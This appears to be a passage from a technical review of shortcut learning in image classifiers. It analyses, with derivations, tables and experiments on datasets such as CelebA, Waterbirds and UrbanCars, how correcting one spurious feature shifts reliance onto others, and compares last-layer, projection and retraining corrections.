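Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, provide a way to check how much starvation occurs. They assigned a texture to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, laid a texture over each photograph, and varied how often it matched the photograph's class in training. They then trained simple classifiers on seven kinds of fixed features, including those of DINOv2 and CLIP. The table shows averages over the seven kinds.

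| Texture matches class in training | Accuracy when texture misleads | Answers that follow the misleading texture | Accuracy with texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

When the texture matched the label 75% of the time, the classifiers lost only about three points of accuracy once the researchers removed it, even though they followed a misleading texture much more often. This suggests that they had still learned about the object, and that at this level the texture mostly outweighed the evidence from the object without replacing it. Severe loss appeared only when the texture always matched the label. The shortcuts in UrbanCars match the label 95% of the time, and the experiment has no result between 75% and 100%, so it doesn't show how large the loss would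 be at that level.

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on images in which the texture was uninformative. These networks followed a misleading texture only 6.8% of the time. That rose to 82.7% after one further pass through images in which the texture reliably predicted the class, and to 100% after 48 passes. Learning to classify without the texture did almost nothing to stop the networks from relying on it later. Before these passes, they did not recognise the objects very well, with 30.5% accuracy on images with misleading textures, so plenty of training signal remained for an easier feature.

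*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one, symbols, when both were equally present. When the researchers added false patterns to the low-level cue, the network began to use the symbols as well. The symbols took by far the most passes through the data to learn, which may explain why the network had not used them before.

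Which feature a network prefers also depends on how it is trained. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that a network trained on coloured digits relied on colour early and on the digit later. Smaller batches, meaning fewer images per training step, reduced its reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. The paper's theory treats training examples as players that reinforce either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network. In this theory, training on the whole dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the core feature. This result assumes that the network already contains two separate parts. But if batch size matters this much, the same correction could have different side effects in two training runs on the same images.

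### Why small weights spread over several features

The other explanation applies even if no feature is easier than another. A network usually has more weights than training images, so many settings of the weights fit the images equally well. In a linear model, gradient descent starting from zero ends at the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) works out what this means for a model with several spurious features.

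Their example has three core features, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and the correct answer is always

$$y=2z_1+2z_2+2z_3.$$

There are also two spurious features,

$$s_1=z_1-3z_2,\qquad s_2=z_1-3z_3.$$

The training set is a single point, z = (1, 0, 0), with y = 2. At this point both spurious features equal 1.

$z_2$ and $z_3$ are zero in training, so their weights stay at zero. The weights on $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ must add up to 2. Putting the total weight on $z_1$ would give a sum of squares of 4. Splitting it equally, with 2/3 on each, gives the minimum, 4/3.

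If a developer deletes $s_1$ and retrains the model, the two remaining weights must still add up to 2, and the smallest solution sets each to 1.

| | With both spurious features | After deleting $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on $z_1$ | 2/3 | 1 |
| Weight on $s_1$ | 2/3 | none |
| Weight on $s_2$ | 2/3 | 1 |
| Implied weight on $z_1$ (correct value 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Implied weight on $z_2$ (correct value 2) | −2 | 0 |
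| Implied weight on $z_3$ (correct value 2) | −2 | −3 |

Raising $s_2$ by one unit while holding everything else fixed used to change the prediction by 2/3 and now changes it by 1. The model has become 50% more sensitive to $s_2$, although neither that feature nor its relation to the target has changed.

The implied weights come from writing the spurious features in terms of the core ones. Before the deletion, the model predicts

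$$\tfrac23 z_1+\tfrac23(z_1-3z_2)+\tfrac23(z_1-3z_3)=2z_1-2z_2-2z_3,$$

and afterwards it predicts

$$z_1+(z_1-3z_3)=2z_1-3z_3.$$

Both versions fit the training point exactly, but they make different errors elsewhere. In a group of test cases that differ only in $z_2$, the deletion cuts the mean squared error by three quarters, because the implied weight is now 2 away from the correct value instead of 4. In a group that differs only in $z_3$, the deletion raises the error by 56%, because the distance grows from 4 to 5.

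### When a deletion raises or lowers another weight

For any number of spurious features, Khani and Liang show that the weight on feature i is

$$\hat w_i=\frac{\theta^\top\Pi\beta_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat w_j\,\beta_i^\top\Pi\beta_j}{1+\beta_i^\top\Pi\beta_i}.$$

Here θ holds the true weights, $\beta_i$ holds the coefficients that define spurious feature i, and Π keeps only the directions in which the training data vary. The first term in the numerator measures how well the feature matches the target in training. The sum subtracts what the other spurious features already account for. In the example, the weight on $s_2$ is (2 − 2/3)/2 = 2/3 before the deletion and 2/2 = 1 after it.

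If two spurious features don't overlap in the training data, deleting one leaves the weight on the other unchanged. The formula also allows downward transfer, where deleting one feature shrinks the weight on another. Suppose there are two training points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 2 and 0. Spurious feature A equals 1 at both points, and spurious feature B equals 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The smallest weights that fit are 0.8 on A and −0.4 on B. B is useful only because it cancels part of A's error at the second point, so its weight goes to zero when A is deleted.

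Khani and Liang also give an exact condition for when deleting a single spurious feature increases a group's error. A model that uses the feature in effect extends the relationship it learned in training to directions the training data never covered. Deleting the feature increases the error if that relationship has the same sign in those directions and the learned weight is less than twice the weight that would work best there. The more the group varies along a direction, the more that direction counts.

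Deleting a spurious feature can increase the error even if the feature is independent of the label in both the training and the test data. Balancing a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a spurious feature is harmless to remove.

### Hair colour and earrings

Khani and Liang tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A small network used each photograph, along with separate labels for hair colour and earrings, to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. The researchers trained it on 1,000 labelled examples, with and without the hair-colour input, and repeated each experiment 50 times.

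| | Hair colour and earrings | Earrings only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy under either earring label | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| No lipstick or earrings | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Earrings without lipstick | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| Lipstick without earrings | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Both lipstick and earrings | 94.2% | 95.0% |

In the second row, an answer counts as correct only if it is right whichever earring label the network receives. Accuracy by this measure fell by 1.8 points when the researchers removed hair colour, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The network also did worse on both groups where earrings were misleading and slightly better on both where they were helpful. This is the pattern to expect if the network relied more on earrings.

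The effect is small but probably not due to chance. The reported spread for the second row was 0.4 points in both cases. People with earrings and no lipstick made up only 3.4% of the 10,000 test images, so the 3.7-point loss for this group corresponds to roughly 13 images.

The network might not have given earrings more weight, though. Losing the helpful evidence from hair colour could also have made a misleading earring label harder to outweigh. The researchers removed only a label, and the hair was still visible in the photograph. Deleting a separate input is much easier than removing background information from an image network's features, where the correction may also damage other features.

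### What the two explanations predict

The preference for small weights is partly a preference for easy features. Holstege and colleagues rewrote the usual penalty on squared weights in terms of each direction's contribution to the score. The penalty becomes

$$\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the features along direction j and $v_j$ is the weight after rescaling every direction to the same variance. A direction with four times the variance incurs a quarter of the penalty for the same contribution. In Khani and Liang's example, if $s_2$ had the value 2 at the training point instead of 1, it would supply 1.6 of the required 2 after the deletion, and $z_1$ only 0.4. Rescaling the features removes this advantage, but the smallest weights may still be spread over several features.

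Both explanations predict that another feature can gain when it overlaps with the shortcut and helps predict the label. Under the order-of-preference explanation, the easiest remaining feature gains most, even if it is not the most reliable. Under the small-weights explanation, the gain spreads over all the features that can help, including the core ones. In the example, the weight on $z_1$ rose by as much as the weight on $s_2$.

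In UrbanCars, networks learned the background before the companion object. If this order reflects preference, the background should be the stronger replacement. Li and colleagues' results fit this prediction. With all four methods they tested, correcting for the object widened the background gap more than correcting for the background widened the object gap, though the difference was only 0.4 points for group DRO.

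The amount of training data should matter more if another feature takes over because of a preference for small weights than if it does so because of gradient starvation. As the training set covers more directions, fewer settings of the weights fit it, so the preference for small weights has less effect. Khani and Liang saw this with pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to name the left digit, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. With 1,000 labelled examples, removing the right digit's label as an input raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1% and lowered it on matching pairs from 96.6% to 94.8%. These differences shrank with more training data. More data would not necessarily help against gradient starvation if the easy feature still fitted nearly all the new examples.

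Some results fit neither explanation in its simple form. When Alavi covered the corner patch in photographs of cats and dogs, the networks responded less to the colour tint and the border. Both still predicted the label, so the responses to them should have risen. The networks may have used some of the same internal features to detect the patch and the border, which would explain part of the result.

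### Where the linear results may fail

In Khani and Liang's theory, the features stay fixed and only their weights change. A retrained deep network can also learn different features. If the background is removed, it might learn the bird's shape, which the linear model can't do. The theory also assumes that the core features determine the target exactly, which is not true of a blurred or half-hidden bird.

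Linear and nonlinear networks can also differ in which features they favour. Using an approximation for very wide networks, Hermann and colleagues proved that a two-layer linear network has no bias towards more available features, while a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, does. This seems to conflict with Holstege and colleagues' finding that linear classifiers favour high-variance directions. The likely reason is that Hermann and colleagues studied two features with the full data distribution, whereas Holstege and colleagues studied classifiers that could fit their training set in many ways. Whether a linear classifier shows the bias may therefore depend on how many different classifiers fit the training data.

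One of Khani and Liang's predictions failed in a neural network. They used the full model, which received the earring label, to label 50,000 more photographs. They then trained a new model on these and the original examples without giving it the earring label. Under the linear theory, the two models should make identical predictions. In the CelebA experiment, their overall accuracies were almost the same, at 83.5% and 83.2%. But on people with earrings and no lipstick, the full model was right 33.3% of the time and the new one 58.7%.

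## Can the shift be predicted, and is it a real change in what the model weighs?

A simple model predicts which images a classifier will get wrong more often after a shortcut is corrected, and its predictions mostly hold in tests on deep networks. In this model, the extra errors come from losing the shortcut's helpful evidence, not from greater sensitivity to another factor. Real networks clearly show this loss, and sometimes they also become more sensitive to another shortcut.

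### Evidence as votes

Alavi analyses a linear classifier for two equally common classes. Each image has one core feature and several shortcuts, and each feature points to one class or the other. A feature points to the right class in a fixed proportion p of the training images. The features vary independently among images of the same class.

Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs. Water then appears behind 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, so seeing water multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19. A watermark multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each feature adds or subtracts

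$$v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This amount is the feature's vote. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with the usual loss, learns exactly these votes given unlimited data, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. Covering a shortcut means randomising it in the training images, so it matches the label half the time and its vote becomes log 1, which is zero.

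If the core feature points to the right class, the margin in favour of that class is

$$M=v_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful}}v_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}v_j,$$

where the sums include only uncovered shortcuts. The classifier is right when M is positive.

In this example, a core feature matches the label in 90% of training images, a background matches in 95% and a watermark matches in 85%. Their votes are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The table gives the margin for each group of images before and after covering.

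| What misleads | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +6.88 | +5.14 | +3.93 | +2.20 |
| Watermark only | +3.41 | +5.14 | +0.46 | +2.20 |
| Background only | +0.99 | −0.75 | +3.93 | +2.20 |
| Both | −2.48 | −0.75 | +0.46 | +2.20 |

Before any correction, the classifier is wrong only when both shortcuts mislead. When only the background misleads, the bird and the watermark together outweigh it by 0.99. Covering the watermark removes 1.73 of their combined support, so the classifier gets these images wrong. It gets them right again when the background is covered too.

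Covering only the background works much better. The model then classifies every group correctly, with a margin of at least 0.46, because the bird's vote of 2.20 exceeds the vote of the only remaining shortcut.

### Why the worst group improves while another gets worse

The worst group is always the one in which every uncovered shortcut points to the wrong class. Its margin is the core vote minus the votes of all the uncovered shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut removes one of the subtracted votes, so this margin rises and worst-group accuracy cannot fall.

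Worst-group accuracy need not rise either. In the example, covering the watermark improves the worst margin from −2.48 to −0.75, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero. The classifier also gets two groups wrong instead of one, so overall accuracy would drop from 75% to 50% if all four groups were equally common.

For a group in which shortcut j was helpful, covering j lowers the margin by $v_j$. The group goes from right to wrong exactly when

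$$0<M\le v_j.$$

The condition explains why the order of the corrections matters in the example. When only the background misleads, the margin of 0.99 is smaller than the watermark's vote, so covering the watermark makes the model misclassify the group. When only the watermark misleads, the margin of 3.41 is larger than the background's vote, so the model still classifies the group correctly with the background covered.

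Such reversals were uncommon when Alavi simulated 200 random versions of the model with three shortcuts. Among the 9,600 cases in which a correction removed a helpful vote, the rule predicted a change from right to wrong in 813, or about 8%.

The theory also gives a condition for stopping early. The model classifies every group correctly once the core vote exceeds the sum of the uncovered shortcut votes, and covering the largest shortcut votes first reaches this point fastest.

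### More errors without more sensitivity

In the example, covering the watermark leaves the background's contribution to the score at 2.94. Changing a helpful background to a misleading one lowers the score by twice that, 5.89, both before and after the correction. Sensitivity to the background has not changed, so by the definition used here no sensitivity has transferred, but accuracy on images where only the background is misleading falls from 100% to 0%.

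A wider gap can therefore come from a stronger response to the remaining shortcut or just from losing the support of the removed one. Li and colleagues' results for UrbanCars fit either explanation.

The votes stay fixed because each one depends only on how often its feature matches the label. This follows from two assumptions, that the features are independent within a class and that the classifier has enough data to learn the true odds. If watermarks appeared mainly on lake photographs, even among waterbirds, the two features would partly duplicate each other. Logistic regression would then usually give each a smaller weight, and the weight on one would grow after the other was removed.

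Votes based on log-odds also leave out what Hermann and colleagues call availability, or how easy a feature is to use. Features in a nonlinear network can also interfere with each other during learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network with a core feature that is hard to learn. The class depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input is informative alone. The shortcut is a single input that correlates with the class. The paper proves that learning the shortcut eventually suppresses the core feature, and that the shortcut always dominates when its correlation with the class is as strong as possible. In such a network, a correction could both remove the shortcut's vote and change the weight on the core feature.

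### When all the weights grow together

The weights in a linear classifier can also rise without changing the balance between features. This happens when every uncovered feature matches the label in every training image. The log-odds would then be infinite, and ordinary training increases the weights without limit, while their proportions approach those of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the training images as far as possible from the boundary between the classes.

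Alavi proves that the same rule of adding and subtracting applies here, except that a feature's contribution depends on the square of its size in the data. In one example, the core feature has size 1 and three shortcuts have sizes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the last two shortcuts point to the wrong class, the correct class gets 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and the wrong class gets 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13, so the classifier is right. Covering the first shortcut removes the 0.81, which leaves 1 against 1.13 and makes the classifier wrong.

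Because the weights grow without limit, Alavi compares them after rescaling them so that their squares add up to 1. On this scale, the weight on the second shortcut rises from 0.467 to 0.548 and the weight on the third from 0.408 to 0.480. Both rise by about 17%, but so does the weight on the core feature. Increasing every weight by the same proportion makes a classifier more confident but doesn't change its answers, so the new errors still come from the lost 0.81.

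In Khani and Liang's example, both remaining weights also rose by the same factor, from 2/3 to 1. But their model predicts a number, so the larger weights do change its predictions.

Editing the remaining shortcut and measuring the change in score can separate lost support from changed weight, which accuracy by group cannot do. Alavi warns that the general scale of the scores differs between training runs, so it helps to also measure the response to the core feature, for example by replacing the bird with one of the other class. If the responses to the watermark and the bird have both doubled, their balance is the same.

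### Cats and dogs with four shortcuts

Alavi tested the theory on the cat and dog networks, which had been trained with the patch, tint, border and grating covered in every combination. Each network classified the same 2,000 photographs with every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts.

There are 32 ways to cover one more shortcut and 16 groups to check each time, which makes 512 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 371 of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. In the 148 cases where the newly covered shortcut had been helpful and a shortcut that was still uncovered was misleading, accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average.

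Agreement on direction is limited evidence for lost support, because accuracy would also fall in the same groups if covering the patch made a network more sensitive to a misleading border.

The measured responses are more informative. A response is the average change in score when one shortcut in an image switches from helpful to misleading while the others stay helpful. The response to uncovered shortcuts averaged 5.50 in the uncorrected networks and 5.27 in the corrected ones. The drop of 32.7 points therefore occurred without a general rise in sensitivity to the remaining shortcuts.

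Individual shortcuts behaved differently, as the extreme case shows.

| Shortcut | Response with nothing covered | Response with the other three covered |
|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 7.52 | 6.00 |
| Colour tint | 3.56 | 3.14 |
| Border | 7.37 | 5.82 |
| Grating | 3.56 | 6.05 |

Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time in training, so under the logistic model the response to each should be 5.89, whatever else is covered. With only one shortcut left, the networks' response was very close to this for the patch, the border and the grating. The response to the tint was well below it, perhaps because the tint was too faint for the networks to use fully.

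The uncorrected networks responded more strongly to the patch and the border than those odds justify. This suggests another explanation for why covering the patch reduced the response to the border. Part of that reduction may be an exaggerated response returning to normal.

The effect of the grating changed in the opposite direction, and its rise is a real increase in sensitivity. In the seed that shows this best, the uncorrected network hardly used the grating, and randomising it moved the score by 0.08 on average. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts, the same edit moved the score by 2.97. Harmless edits, such as adding a small amount of noise, moved the retrained network's score by no more than 0.26, so a general increase in the scale of its scores can't explain the change.

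When a correction only removes support, a developer can predict the new errors by testing the uncorrected network, because that network already responds to the other shortcut. But such a test would not have revealed the danger from the grating.

Alavi also checked whether votes add up inside a deep network. For each test image, Alavi measured the effect of changing each shortcut alone, then summed these effects to predict accuracy when two or more shortcuts were misleading. Across 880 combinations of network and group, the prediction was off by 1.0 percentage point on average. Using one average effect per shortcut for all images raised the average error to 2.9 points, with a worst case of almost 70 points.

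The measured effects predicted the result of a further correction less precisely. Alavi used each image's response to a shortcut to estimate how accuracy would change after covering that shortcut. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.85. This method assumes the responses to everything else stay the same, so some of the mismatch may come from the model weighing other factors differently. Some may also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

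Worst-group accuracy nearly matched the theory. It rose or stayed within half a point in 94% of the 32 steps, and the largest fall was 0.9 points. But it was close to zero for most combinations. It averaged 0.0% with nothing covered, 6.3% with three shortcuts covered, and 70.9% with all four covered. The animals themselves were weaker evidence than any single shortcut, so one uncovered shortcut was usually enough to keep worst-group accuracy low.

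### A prediction that failed

Accuracy should not have changed in groups where the newly covered shortcut had been helpful and all the misleading ones were already covered. With no misleading vote left, the correction would make the margin smaller but leave it positive. Accuracy nevertheless fell by 8.5 points on average over the 108 comparisons.

Most of the loss came from covering the last shortcut, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. The average loss in the other cases was 1.8 points.

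The prediction assumed that the core feature always points to the right class, but in the bird example it does so in only 90% of training images. When the bird is misleading, perhaps because it is blurred, it contributes −2.20 to the total. A helpful background and watermark still bring the total to +2.48, so the classifier is right. Covering the background lowers the total to −0.46, and the classifier is wrong. Accuracy on images with no misleading shortcut therefore falls from 100% to 90%.

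The cats and dogs were much harder to recognise than this. With all four shortcuts covered, the networks were right about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a core vote of only 0.99. One remaining shortcut with a vote of 2.94 could therefore correct the networks' answers on nearly every image where the animal was misleading. When Alavi covered that shortcut too, accuracy dropped to about what the networks could achieve from the animal alone.

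The theory can include an unreliable core feature, so this failure doesn't contradict the idea of votes. But it rules out the simpler claim that a correction harms only groups in which another shortcut misleads the model. These losses are also hard to explain by greater sensitivity to other shortcuts, because every shortcut still in use indicated the right answer.

### Eight shortcuts, four of them covered

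Alavi tested whether learning to ignore several shortcuts teaches a network to ignore others of the same kind. Alavi added four more artificial marks to the same photographs, including a second patch and a small checkerboard, then covered only the original four shortcuts.

The networks did not generalise in this way. On groups where only the new marks were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and rose in none. In the other four groups, only one mark was misleading, and the three helpful ones could outweigh it.

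The final figure is almost exactly what a classifier would score if it used only the four new marks. Reversing every mark in a group changes the sign of the total vote, so such a classifier is right on exactly one group in each opposite pair, or eight of the 16 combinations. One of those eight is the combination in which no mark misleads, which Alavi did not count. That leaves seven of the 15 groups Alavi counted, or 46.7%.

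This calculation works for any set of unequal votes. The fall to 47.3% therefore shows that the corrected networks relied on the four remaining marks, but it does not show whether they had become more sensitive to them. Sensitivity may have risen as well, since the networks responded strongly to these marks, with score changes of about 15 to 17, but removing the four original votes would have been enough to cause the errors.

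### Birds with a background and a watermark

In the bird photographs, the core feature is much stronger than the shortcuts. Alavi tested three kinds of network with either the background or the watermark covered. The table shows the response to the uncovered shortcut and the accuracy on images where only that shortcut is misleading. The ResNet-50 results are averages over five seeds, and the CLIP results are averages over three.

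| Network | Covered | Response to the other shortcut | Accuracy when only the other misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Background | 2.6 → 3.3 | 97.3% → 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Watermark | 4.4 → 5.0 | 91.9% → 86.2% |
| CLIP, all weights retrained | Background | 2.6 → 4.0 | 98.4% → 94.8% |
| CLIP, all weights retrained | Watermark | 2.6 → 4.1 | 96.2% → 90.1% |
| CLIP, linear classifier only | Background | 5.6 → 4.9 | 96.2% → 89.5% |
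| CLIP, linear classifier only | Watermark | 5.5 → 5.6 | 94.5% → 84.2% |

Accuracy fell in all six cases, but the responses did not follow a single pattern. The linear classifier on CLIP most clearly shows lost support. After Alavi covered the background, the classifier responded less to the watermark, yet its error rate on misleading watermarks rose from 3.8% to 10.5%. After the watermark was covered, its response to the background hardly changed, but accuracy still fell by more than 10 points. Alavi does not report CLIP's response to the bird, so a change in the overall scale of the scores could hide some change in the balance.

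The other two networks did become more sensitive to the remaining shortcut. A rough calculation for the ResNet-50 shows how much this could matter. A response measures the change when a shortcut goes from helpful to misleading, so a shortcut's vote is half its response. Before the correction, a helpful background added about 2.2 to the score and a misleading watermark subtracted 1.3. After the background was covered, it added nothing and the watermark subtracted about 1.65. The score therefore shifted by 2.55 against the right class, with 2.2 from losing the background's support and 0.35 from the stronger response to the watermark.

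With the watermark covered instead, lost support accounts for 1.3 of a 1.6 shift. In the retrained CLIP network, it accounts for nearly two thirds of the shift in both cases, so changed weight has a larger role there. These are shares of the change in score, and the shares of the errors could differ.

Even the rise in the ResNet-50 may not mean that it favoured the remaining shortcut over the bird. When Alavi covered the watermark, the response to the background rose by 14%, but the response to swapping the bird rose by 20%, from 9.3 to 11.2. In one network logged in detail with the background covered, swapping the bird also gained more, moving the score 33% more than before, compared with 9% more for randomising the watermark. Networks seem to respond more to other features in general when the background stops being useful, as gradient starvation would predict.

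The rule predicts the direction of accuracy changes well on these photographs. For the ResNet-50, 12 of 16 changes in group accuracy were at least one point and had the same sign in every seed, and all 12 had the predicted sign. The other four were small decreases, also as predicted. For CLIP, all 32 average changes had the predicted sign.

Average votes do not predict how often the network errs. The ResNet-50's average vote for the bird was about 4.7, more than the combined 3.5 for the background and watermark. These averages imply that the uncorrected network should be right even when the background and watermark both mislead, but it was wrong on a third of those images. The errors must come from photographs in which the bird gives less evidence than usual. If a bird contributes only 1.0, a helpful background keeps the answer right despite a misleading watermark. Without the background,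 the watermark's original vote of 1.3 is already enough to make the answer wrong.

### What happens when only half the images are edited

All these results come from training in which every image was edited. Many developers would mix edited and original photographs, and the shortcut would then still partly predict the label. If a watermark matches the label in 85% of the original images and half the images receive a random watermark, it matches in 67.5% of the mixture, and its vote falls from 1.73 to 0.73. In the worked example, images with a misleading background would then have a margin of −0.02, almost a tie.

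Alavi's simulations of the linear model confirm that partial editing weakens the effect. When every image was edited, 98.4% of the predicted changes from right to wrong occurred, compared with 34.6% when half were edited. Partial editing also weakens the correction, because the classifier continues to use the shortcut.

Deep networks did not show the same reduction. On cats and dogs, the average drop where support was lost was 29.9 points with half the images edited and 32.7 with all of them edited. On birds, covering the background lowered accuracy on misleading watermarks by 3.8 points in both cases. One likely reason is that Alavi trained the deep networks, but not the half-edited simulations, with an extra penalty for giving different answers to the original and edited versions of an image. The penalty discourages use of the shortcut even on unedited images, but it did not remove the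 shortcuts completely. With all four covered on cats and dogs, worst-group accuracy reached 40.3% with half the images edited and 70.9% with all of them edited.

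## Does it matter whether the correction is made in the last layer, inside the network or by retraining?

How well the correction works and what side effects it has both depend on the method. Removing a shortcut's direction from a network's internal representation changes the response to anything that overlaps with it there, including factors unrelated to the label. Refitting the last layer works well only if the network has already learned to recognise the object. Retraining the whole network can teach it to recognise the object, but the network may also learn new shortcuts.

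All three corrections change how the network computes the score w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's features for an image x and w is the last layer's weights. Last-layer retraining changes w, an edit inside the network changes φ(x), and full retraining changes both.

### The geometry of removing a direction

Suppose a developer has found the direction in which the features move when a watermark appears. Call it v, and let its length be 1. A projection removes the part of every image's features that lies along v:

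$$\varphi(x)\;\to\;\varphi(x)-\big(v\cdot\varphi(x)\big)\,v.$$

The score then no longer responds to movement along v. Another factor, such as lighting, moves the features in some other direction u. Before the edit, one unit of that movement changes the score by w·u. Afterwards it changes the score by

$$w\cdot u-(w\cdot v)(v\cdot u).$$

The side effect therefore equals the score's dependence on the removed direction multiplied by the overlap between the two directions. The table shows this calculation for w = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0).

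| Direction u | Overlap with v | Response before | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the shortcut itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the response quadruples because the edit removes one of two effects that had nearly cancelled. For example, dimming the light might lower the score by 0.6 by making a watermark fainter, and raise it by 0.8 through other features. The uncorrected network's score would rise by only 0.2, so the network would seem almost insensitive to lighting. Removing the watermark direction would leave the full increase of 0.8.

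If the score used the shortcut at all, the response stays exactly the same only for directions at right angles to v. The formula does not include the labels or the training data, so a projection can change the response to pose or lighting even if these factors are independent of the class. Explanations based on competition between predictive features do not cover this case.

The size of the effect depends on the overlap. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But the factors in photographs don't correspond to random directions. Mertia and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.58 in CLIP between the UrbanCars background and the companion object.

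The formula is exact only when the edit comes just before the last layer. If the edit comes earlier, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so a local slope that differs between images has to replace the weights w. The same edit could then raise the response to lighting in one photograph and lower it in another.

### Projection when directions overlap

Using the CLIP figure of 0.58, if a classifier has a response of 1 to both the background and the companion object, removing the background direction lowers its response to the object to 0.42. That would be useful, since the object is also a shortcut. But if the response to the background was 2, the response to the object would become 1 − 2 × 0.58 = −0.16, and a cow beside the car would count slightly in favour of "urban".

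These figures are for an unchanged last layer, but Bai and colleagues trained a new classifier on CLIP's features after the projection. An overlap of 0.58 leaves about 81% of the length of the object direction intact, so a new classifier can still use the object and give it more weight than before. This may partly explain why their corrections for the background and for the object had opposite side effects.

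Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of correction methods that includes this kind of projection. *Reactive Model Correction*, which gives the example of "hurdle" and "stripes", proposes suppressing the direction only under certain conditions. Images that don't meet the conditions keep all their features. In images that do, suppressing "hurdle" still affects "stripes", so a horse standing beside a hurdle could lose some of the evidence that it isn't a zebra.

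Another option is to leave the direction in place and stop further training from increasing the model's reliance on it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for language models in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They argue that deleting a direction also deletes any useful information the pretrained model encoded along it.

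Their method fine-tunes the model once and treats the dominant pattern in the weight changes as the shortcut. It then discards those changes and fine-tunes the model again, removing that pattern from every update. In one test, fine-tuning on insecure code had made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method eliminated those answers and kept 98% of ordinary fine-tuning's performance on the coding task. It only prevents new reliance on a shortcut, so it would not remove one that a vision model had learned before fine-tuning.

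### Switching off one learned feature

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor target for an edit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry tends to have one recognisable meaning, such as "wheel", and researchers call these entries features too.

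*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes how such features combine inside a vision transformer. For one photograph of a freight car, the researchers traced the late "freight car" feature back to earlier features for graffiti, a container and wheels. Graffiti is a shortcut because it often appears on the freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and one shortcut feature in each of six other classes.

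They then tested how well the model separated real examples of each class from images that showed only the shortcut. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a real example scores higher than a shortcut-only image. Switching off a feature found in a single photograph raised the average AUC over the seven classes from 0.854 to 0.904. A method that analyses all the training images of a class raised it to 0.917, so using a single photograph achieved about four fifths of that improvement.

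Overall ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%, which is weak evidence that there were no side effects. Each class makes up only 0.1% of the validation images, so a model could stop recognising an entire class and lose no more than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The paper gives no separate results for the response to containers or wheels, or for other classes in which graffiti might be useful evidence.

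Switching off a feature has one advantage over projection because it subtracts the feature's direction only from images in which the feature was active. A photograph without graffiti should therefore change very little. In photographs with graffiti, any overlap between that direction and others has the same effect as it does with projection.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, switched off features that nobody had selected as important and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. They used a related kind of dictionary that covers all layers at once.

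| Model | No features off | Random features off | Ten most important features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The researchers describe the influence of the random features as minimal. It was smaller than that of the important features, but it still changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points, up in CLIP and down in the other two models. Chen and colleagues also used their method to remove the shortcut in Waterbirds, where it outperformed comparable methods by 11.0%.

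### Which layers carry the shortcut

Editing one layer would work best if the shortcut were located in that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for such a layer and did not find one.

The experiments used two versions of each dataset. In the clean version, the background (or other shortcut) did not predict the label, and in the skewed version it almost always predicted it. Each network was divided into six blocks, from the first layer to the last, and some blocks learned from clean data while the others learned from skewed data. All the blocks learned at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours. A pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds had an error of 2.1% on clean test images when every block learned from clean data and 18.2% when every block learned from skewed data.

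In a test with watermarks on small photographs, training just one block on skewed data produced at most 10% of the extra error. The shortcut therefore depended on several blocks working together.

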